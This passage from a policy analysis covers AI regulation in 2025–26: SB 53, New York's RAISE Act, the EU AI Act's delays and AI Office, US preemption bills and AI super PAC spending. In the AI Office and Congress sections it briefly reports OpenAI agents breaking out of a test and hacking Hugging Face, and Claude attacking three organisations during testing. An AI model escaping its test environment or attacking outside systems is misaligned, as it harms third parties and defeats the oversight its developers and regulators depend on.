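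A calculation with invented figures shows the logic. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, in which case it would cause $30 billion of damage, and that a strict rule costing $4 billion would prevent all of it. The expected benefit is $3 billion, so the rule is not worth adopting now. A reporting law that costs $50 million and reveals in time whether the danger is real would let the government adopt the strict rule only if it were needed, for an expected gain of

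0.1 × ($30 billion − $4 billion) = $2.6 billion.

The reporting law would be worth its cost even with only a 2 per cent chance of exposing a real danger in time. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which could lead a government to spend $4 billion on a danger that does not exist.

Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise would accept much of this. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before making "highly committal policy". Bommasani then became a lead author of the California panel's report, which recommended disclosure and incident reporting. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz would wait longer, until researchers know how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of extinction risk, because there are no past data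 to check them against. Their objection applies more strongly to banning a model than to asking its developer what it has found.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing on motives. They print a sentence from Lofgren's letter beside old statements on tobacco and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. Similar wording does not show that Lofgren was wrong or acting for an industry. They fairly object that Bommasani's 2024 article did not disclose that five of its authors had ties to companies. They also call the risk of unnecessary paperwork negligible, but California's business groups warned that hackers and foreign governments might steal the risk reports sent to the state. SB 53 tries to prevent this by keeping the reports confidential and limiting who can read them.

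When the Republican Diane Dixon asked Wiener how the state could be sure of not stifling innovation, he gave a political reason for acting early. If California did nothing and something went badly wrong, he said, the reaction might do far more damage to innovation. The friction model makes the same prediction about neglected problems. Dixon voted for the bill, according to FastDemocracy.

### New York's RAISE Act

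In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was closer to SB 1047. It required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including some that had not yet caused harm, and let state officials read most of what companies redacted from their safety plans. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

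The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states. New York soon followed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to SB 53. They removed the ban on releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and, unlike California, created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the state Assembly, was by then running for Congress.

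In both states, the legislature passed strict rules and the governor insisted on weaker ones. A governor is an efficient target for lobbying because companies have to persuade only one person. But governors also answer for the whole state's economy, which gives them honest reasons to worry about costs that an individual legislator can ignore.

### Whether SB 53 is a first step

SB 53's supporters present it as a start. The law states that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need further legislation. Woodside calls the law's disclosure rules "evidence-generating policy". From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on safety incidents, the attorney general on whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology on whether the definitions still fit the technology.

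None of this tightens the law automatically. Members of the Montreal Protocol could speed up cuts in CFCs by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new bill over the objections of the same companies. The evidence may also be thin, because the incident figures will be anonymous totals and companies need not report a theft that has hurt nobody. A low total could therefore be mistaken for safety. New York's experience is also discouraging, because the state brought its stricter bill closer to California's law rather than prompting California to tighten its own.

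SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and large developers published the frameworks it requires. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. The dispute shows that the law can be useful, since outsiders could compare a company's conduct with its written promises. But only the attorney general can bring a case, and vaguer promises make violations harder to catch. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it has no track record yet.

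The computing threshold could also become outdated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. SB 53's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company could release a dangerous model below that threshold without publishing a risk assessment. Newsom warned in 2024 that a law based on size might miss dangerous models, but SB 53, which he later signed, also relies on size. SB 1047 would have let a state agency lower the computing threshold from January 2027, though not the $100 million cost test. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and a federal law could displace the whole act before the legislature makes one.

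## The EU AI Act after its adoption

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, left many of its details to standards bodies, a code of practice and 27 national governments. California's SB 53, a much narrower law, was almost complete when Newsom signed it. The AI Act is therefore a good case of post-enactment politics, the bargaining over a law's details, timing and enforcement after a legislature has passed it. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in 1964 that passing a law often reassures the public, which then stops watching, while organised groups go on negotiating what the law will mean in practice.

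### What the Act covers

Most of the Act classifies AI by its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next tier, high-risk AI, includes systems that mark exams, sort job applications or decide who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as surgical robots. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the rules before it goes on sale.

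General-purpose models have separate rules. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

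The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans were to apply from February 2025, the duties on model developers from August 2025, most high-risk duties from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027. The Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026.

### How general-purpose models entered the text

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 barely covered general-purpose models, because it regulated AI by use and these models have no single use. National governments had already been discussing the gap for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later they agreed on a position that covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to settle the details later. ChatGPT made it harder to justify leaving the details open. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties directly on developers.

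In November 2023, when negotiators were close to a deal, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would publish information about their models under codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the danger lay in how people used a model. France and Germany also each had a start-up, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with the American developers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders, campaigned publicly against the rules.

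The three governments lost the main argument, because the deal of 8 December 2023 kept binding duties. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. But the final text let developers show compliance through a code of practice and exempted open models without systemic risk from some documentation requirements, which suited Mistral. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed MEPs who had heard that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies.

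### Standards that came late

The Act requires, for example, that high-risk systems have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into tests, and a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

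Part of the delay was predictable, because the Commission made its request a year before the Act's text was final. The committees also work by consensus, and most of their members have other jobs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the main committee, which turns the Act's general phrases into specific requirements, came from companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent from civil society. Companies dominate standards committees in most industries because they have the expertise and can pay for their employees' time. The figures do not show that anyone slowed the work down.

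### Who wrote the code of practice

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code for general-purpose models. One was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

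The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the largest developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants had far less chance to speak. Some extra access was reasonable, because the code describes how developers should run their own tests. However, one change in the third draft favoured the companies. It moved discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to a list of risks that they might consider. Rights groups objected, but the drafters could reply that the Act ties systemic risk to what the most capable models can do, and that much simpler software can also discriminate.

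Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that it complies.

### What the EU changed in 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act. Duties for high-risk AI systems would start only once the Commission had confirmed that standards and guidance were available, or on a final date if it had not done so by then. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, which removed an incentive for companies on the standards committees to postpone their own duties by working slowly.

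Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a deal on amending the Act, expected in late April, was delayed because negotiators disagreed about the list of regulated products. MEPs approved the agreed text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and national governments approved it on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

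| | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
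| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | Yes |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The AI Act's duties on model developers began on schedule, but the EU delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

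For some systems the delay will last much longer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that if a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. If a company launches a program in November 2027 that sorts job applications, it could sell the same version for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

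The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software meant only for convenience or efficiency. They moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and required the Commission to add equivalent rules to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Companies now have to support their staff in learning about AI, whereas before they had to "ensure" that staff understood it.

Other changes made the Act stricter. The new ban on sexual images followed a scandal in early 2026 over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users had asked to undress women in photographs. Parliament and the governments also rejected the Commission's plan to let companies stop registering systems they had judged not to be high-risk, but shortened the registration form.

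### Did lobbying cause the delay?

Most of the figures on lobbying over the Act come from campaign groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials disclosed for 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. With LobbyControl, it also added up the spending that technology companies and their associations declared in the EU's lobbying register, which rose from €113 million a year in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Companies report these sums themselves, and the sums cover all digital laws without showing how much was spent on the AI Act. The meeting count leaves out meetings with junior officials and does not show what anyone agreed.

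In early July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk duties and those on general-purpose models by two years. A Commission spokesman promptly ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk duties. The reversal moved the text toward what the companies had requested, though the standards bodies had missed their second deadline in the meantime, which gave the Commission a new and legitimate reason to change its mind.

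The European Union attributes the delay to missing standards and to governments that were slow to set up national authorities. It also says that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs by more than it was worth. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what the Act required and perhaps redo the work later. The rules also cost smaller companies much more per system sold. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000. At the higher figure, that is €3,300 per system for a company that sells 100 of them, and €66,000 for a start-up that sells five.

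Supporters of the delay also argued that Europe was falling behind economically. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the burden of EU technology rules in a 2024 report on competitiveness and called for a pause to the high-risk rules a year later. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the amendments as "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The economic argument is weaker than the one about standards, because American and Chinese companies must follow the same rules when they sell in Europe. The rules could still slow down European hospitals and factories that want to use AI. But if the rules are too heavy, postponing them solves little, as Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

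Comparing the two sets of duties helps to distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the best-resourced lobbyists in Brussels, and the Trump administration has repeatedly attacked EU technology rules, yet the duties on model developers started on time. The code of practice for those duties was finished, whereas the standards for the high-risk duties were not, which supports the official explanation. But the high-risk duties also fall on thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, whose governments had votes on the amendments. The model duties fall mainly on a few American companies, so European industry may have had more influence than they did.

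Missing standards also cannot explain the changes unrelated to timing, such as the narrower definition of a safety component or the special treatment of machinery. The dispute that held up the deal in April was about which products the Act should cover. Concern about compliance costs or pressure from manufacturers could explain these changes.

Better evidence should become available. The minutes of the standards committees would show whether company delegates prolonged disputes or the committees were just short of people. Comparing early drafts of the Commission's proposal with the dates of its meetings would show which changes companies had asked for first. Counts of news coverage could test Edelman's idea. If it is right, concessions to industry should cluster in months when the press paid little attention. The ban on sexual images, which followed a scandal, already fits that pattern. The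 clearest test will come in 2027. If companies win another delay even though the standards are ready well before December, the lack of standards will look like a pretext.

It is also unclear whether anyone will defend the new dates. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik found that American reforms tended to last when they created groups that would lose from a reversal. Airline deregulation survived partly because new low-cost carriers depended on it, while Congress reopened many of the tax loopholes it had closed in 1986. The AI Act's natural defenders include auditors and companies that prepared early. The delay hurt both, and companies that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained no advantage over those that had waited.

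### The AI Office

The Commission and national authorities both enforce the Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It does so through its AI Office, which, unlike the British and American institutes, can demand documents, test models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual sales. The 2026 amendments extended its authority to many products that developers build on their own models. When overseeing these products, it can enter a company's premises in the EU and copy its records.

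The AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) reported that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened in June. In early 2025, the German MEP Axel Voss counted only about 85, of whom about 30 were working on the Act, and called for more than 200. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff by July 2026, with 34 in the unit for regulation and compliance and 38 in the unit for AI safety. These two units make up about half the total. Much of the other half works on research and innovation, so the Office both promotes and regulates AI, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.

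Money is only part of the EU AI Office's staffing problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes its difficulty recruiting. The amending law requires the Commission to give the Office enough permanent experts, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Legislators find it easier to grant a power than to fund the staff who would use it, and a staff shortage weakens a law even if no one votes to weaken it.

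The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

By then the Office had its first serious case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, that in October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk also describes an open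 letter from campaigners, researchers and two MEPs, who want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves.

The incidents put pressure on the Commission to act, while the US government pressed it not to. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

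An investigation would have to determine whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some legal experts doubt it. If the doubters are right, the AI Office will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer releases it.

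## AI money, voters and Congress in 2026

Most of the developers that the EU wants to supervise are American, but Congress has passed no safety rules for frontier AI. States have, so the industry's main aim in Washington has been federal preemption of their laws. A federal law can set minimum standards and let states go further, or it can stop them from doing so. In 2026 AI companies, investors and executives took the argument into the congressional elections, paying for campaigns on both sides.

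### The moratorium that failed

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. It contained a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would otherwise have voted against the bill. Her vote would have defeated it. Limited attention is a believable explanation, because the ban took up about two pages of a bill roughly a thousand pages long, although politicians facing criticism have reasons to claim ignorance.

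On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin overstates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, had just agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she withdrew because she feared for laws that protect children and musicians. Without her the ban lacked the votes, so Cruz voted to remove it too. Concern about familiar harms had kept the states free to legislate on less familiar ones, and California passed SB 53 that September.

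Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. A president cannot override state law by executive order, but the threat gave those states a financial reason not to pass AI laws.

### From a ceiling to a floor

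In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but not how people use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that "development" covered everything a developer does before deployment, which would include most safety testing. Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have raised the budget of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, from $15 million to $100 million a year.

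The draft displeased both AI safety campaigners and industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state opposing preemption, and its president complained that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry disliked the audits. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

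In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a rewritten bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model.
- A developer that had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit.
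- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. The summary includes a power for the regulator to raise the coverage thresholds but none to lower them, so the thresholds, like SB 53's, could become outdated as training gets cheaper.

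The July bill barred states only from adding duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan's office says this narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers, whom the June draft had protected. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argued that the bill granted powers but barely set up the office that would use them.

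Days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, two House members introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns (Office of Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) reports that it would have imposed a duty to design against catastrophic risks, let the federal government block releases, and overridden state AI laws. ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to oppose replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

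On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterm elections, members of Congress announced two proposals that would leave stricter state laws in place. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). It would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which addresses the complaint about the missing regulator. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling". The three members published a draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also leave stricter state laws in place.

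| | Stricter state laws on frontier safety | Who checks the models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Blocked on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Licensed private bodies | Commerce secretary, by temporary order |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Blocked | Private evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
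| FRONTIER Act, November | Allowed | Independent private bodies | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Allowed | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Allowed | Independent private bodies | No release without approval |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it would set binding standards and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. The Act's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks models can manage would double five times in that period, increasing about 32-fold.

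The summer's incidents alone did not make preemption disappear, since the Senate negotiators were still planning in September to override state laws. The election may have contributed, but so may the change in sponsors. Obernolte had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so Trahan no longer needed wording that a Republican partner would accept. Maloy wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, a traditional Republican position that has little to do with the midterms.

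### Promises to the White House

While Congress negotiated, the administration relied on voluntary agreements. Trump signed an order in June 2026 for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

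If the companies keep their word, the Accord will put auditors to work before any of the bills reaches a vote. But a company could hire an auditor in December and dismiss it in March without breaking a law, and the next administration could ignore the arrangement. State law might make some of these promises harder to abandon. Under California's SB 53, for instance, a large developer that wrote its audit promise into its published safety framework could be fined for breaking it while the promise was still there. A federal law that barred states from setting stricter rules could remove that protection.

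### Who paid for the campaigns

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related election spending in 2026, each with one arm supporting Republicans and another supporting Democrats.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
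| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Launch | August 2025, with about $100 million | Some months later, to counter Leading the Future |

Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Such a condition has limited force because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

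Published totals differ mainly because they cover different spending. Sledge found in federal records that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, including the general election. The larger figure comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It agrees with *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto groups, leaving about $80 million for AI.

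Leading the Future began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. The difference of about $80 million cannot all have gone to those 68 seats, because the $79 million spent on them includes its rival's spending. State races, staff and general advertising could account for the rest, and the amount announced at launch may have included pledges.

### The primary that Alex Bores lost

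The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, or roughly $23 million in all. Sledge, writing a week before Stan, gives a total of $21.3 million. The difference may come from rounding, amended filings or a different list of allied committees, but not from extra campaigning, since the primary had ended more than four months earlier. Even the lower figure is 42 per cent of what the networks spent on all primaries.

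Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's opponent had lost, but the winner was not an obvious ally. It is impossible to tell from the result whether the group's money made the difference. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side, and Lasher had the advantage in a local primary of having once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. The attacks may even have helped Bores, a little-known state legislator, by making him famous.

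### South Carolina and the trouble with win rates

In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge had calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Even 5 per cent of the final $79 million would be less than $4 million, so either some of the South Carolina money arrived in the last few days or the forecasters Sledge relied on did not rate the race as contested.

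Republicans generally had a bad year in 2026, so the result may not have been a verdict on AI, even though Andrews's nickname for Graham suggests one. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. Voters judging the president's party on its record would explain the losses among both networks' candidates, whereas opposition to light regulation would not explain why Republicans backed by Public First lost.

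The win rates that super PACs advertise are misleading, as White shows with the record of Fairshake, the crypto network on which AI groups modelled their strategy. Fairshake claimed a win rate of about 92 per cent. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its money backed losing candidates. A super PAC can get a high win rate by spending small sums on candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

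Giving to candidates who are sure to win may still help the industry get meetings with them once they are in Congress. A network may also have influence even when its candidates lose, because fear of its spending can change how legislators vote, an effect that election results don't show. Suppose 50 members of Congress each believe that a vote for strict rules carries a one in ten chance of an $8 million campaign against them. If all 50 voted for the rules anyway, the network would have to run five campaigns, at a cost of $40 million, to match that expectation, but it would spend nothing if they all gave way.

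Public First weakens this kind of threat by promising money to the people Leading the Future attacks. The two networks could therefore cancel each other out in elections and still both influence Congress, where members would otherwise have heard from only one side. To detect deterrence, researchers would need to compare how similar legislators voted on AI before and after the New York primary, or find sponsors who dropped a bill after a warning. Members have shown little sign of fear so far, since the strongest bills came after the spending. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

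### What voters were responding to

On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. This is better evidence of feeling about AI than the Senate race in South Carolina, because ballot measures on data centres have no party label. But the results are not equivalent to a national poll, because measures usually reach a ballot where opponents have already organised. Voters can also object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on power bills without having a view on AI models.

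The complaint about power bills has some basis. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American electricity market, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of reserving power stations for 2025–26 to data centres. That is roughly $140 for each of the about 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it. Data centres also reverse the usual imbalance between concentrated and diffuse interests. A town's residents each have a lot at stake and already know their neighbours, while the users who would gain from slightly cheaper or faster AI live all over the world.

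In polls from 2025, more Americans were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and its electricity use than about extinction. In August, Reuters/Ipsos found that 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 per cent were concerned about its electricity use. In June, YouGov found that 43 per cent were concerned that AI might end the human race. The questions differed and the polls predate the incidents of 2026, so the gaps are only a rough guide.

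Agreement with a statement is also a poor measure of salience, meaning how much an issue counts when people vote. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. But when it asked people that year to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly anyone said AI. A politician could reasonably conclude that voters would approve of a safety law but not remember it when they voted.

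That may have changed in 2026, at least for data centres and jobs. Candidates used data centres as an insult, and Sledge attributes the networks' retreat from contested races to a public backlash over both issues. Hashim and colleagues mention a new Transformer poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. People who want quite different things can support a slowdown. A lorry driver who fears losing a job and a researcher who fears losing control of a model would both say yes, but the driver might not care about safety tests.

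### Can anger about data centres produce a safety law?

The failure of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is the best evidence that concern about present harms can support action on long-term risks. Blackburn was defending children and musicians, but the moratorium's defeat also preserved state laws on catastrophic risk. Similarly, groups in ARI's coalition that care mostly about families or consumers signed a letter about loss of control. This helps legislators, who can respond to constituents who are angry now with a bill that also addresses later dangers.

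People who are angry about electricity prices may be satisfied once prices fall. Congress could make data centres pay for their own power stations and retrain workers while leaving frontier models untouched. If a town blocks a data centre, the company may build it in another town and train the same model there. Attention to present harms can also keep future ones off the agenda. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying that he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

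The summer's escapes by AI models are a more promising basis for a safety law than electricity bills, because they resemble the danger the law is meant to prevent. Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" when presenting the SAFE AI Act. But these incidents did little visible damage, and most voters have probably never heard of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked. The incidents seem to have influenced legislators and campaigners more than the public.

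### When companies ask for rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, Anthropic wants rules that start-ups cannot afford. The accusation does not fit the FRONTIER Act or SB 53 well. Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties would apply only once a company's spending on AI reached $1 billion, which would exempt almost every newcomer, though newcomers would still have to expect those duties if they grew.

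The companies' interests are easier to see in preemption. A single federal rule is cheaper for them to follow than fifty state rules, and a weak one is worth more to them. Anthropic was open to the criticism that it wanted a weak rule after *Politico* published, in October, a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways. Evaluators could certify themselves and would compete for the companies' business. The Commerce Department could never set standards for a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a judge, who would consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public. The bill did not require the judge to consider the harm of letting the model continue.

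The requirement for a court hearing can be defended, because a commerce secretary who could halt a model alone might use the power to punish a company the president disliked. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious administration. But that risk does not justify letting evaluators certify themselves, or stopping state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, as the draft would also do. According to Hashim, Anthropic said that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promise. Since no legislature adopted the draft, it is evidence of what the company wanted or was prepared to accept, not of regulatory capture.

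At the end of November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. Brockman is also among the largest donors to Leading the Future. The statement and his donations are compatible, because someone can want a federal standard and no state ones, but it is reasonable to ask how demanding a standard OpenAI would support.

### Before the new Congress

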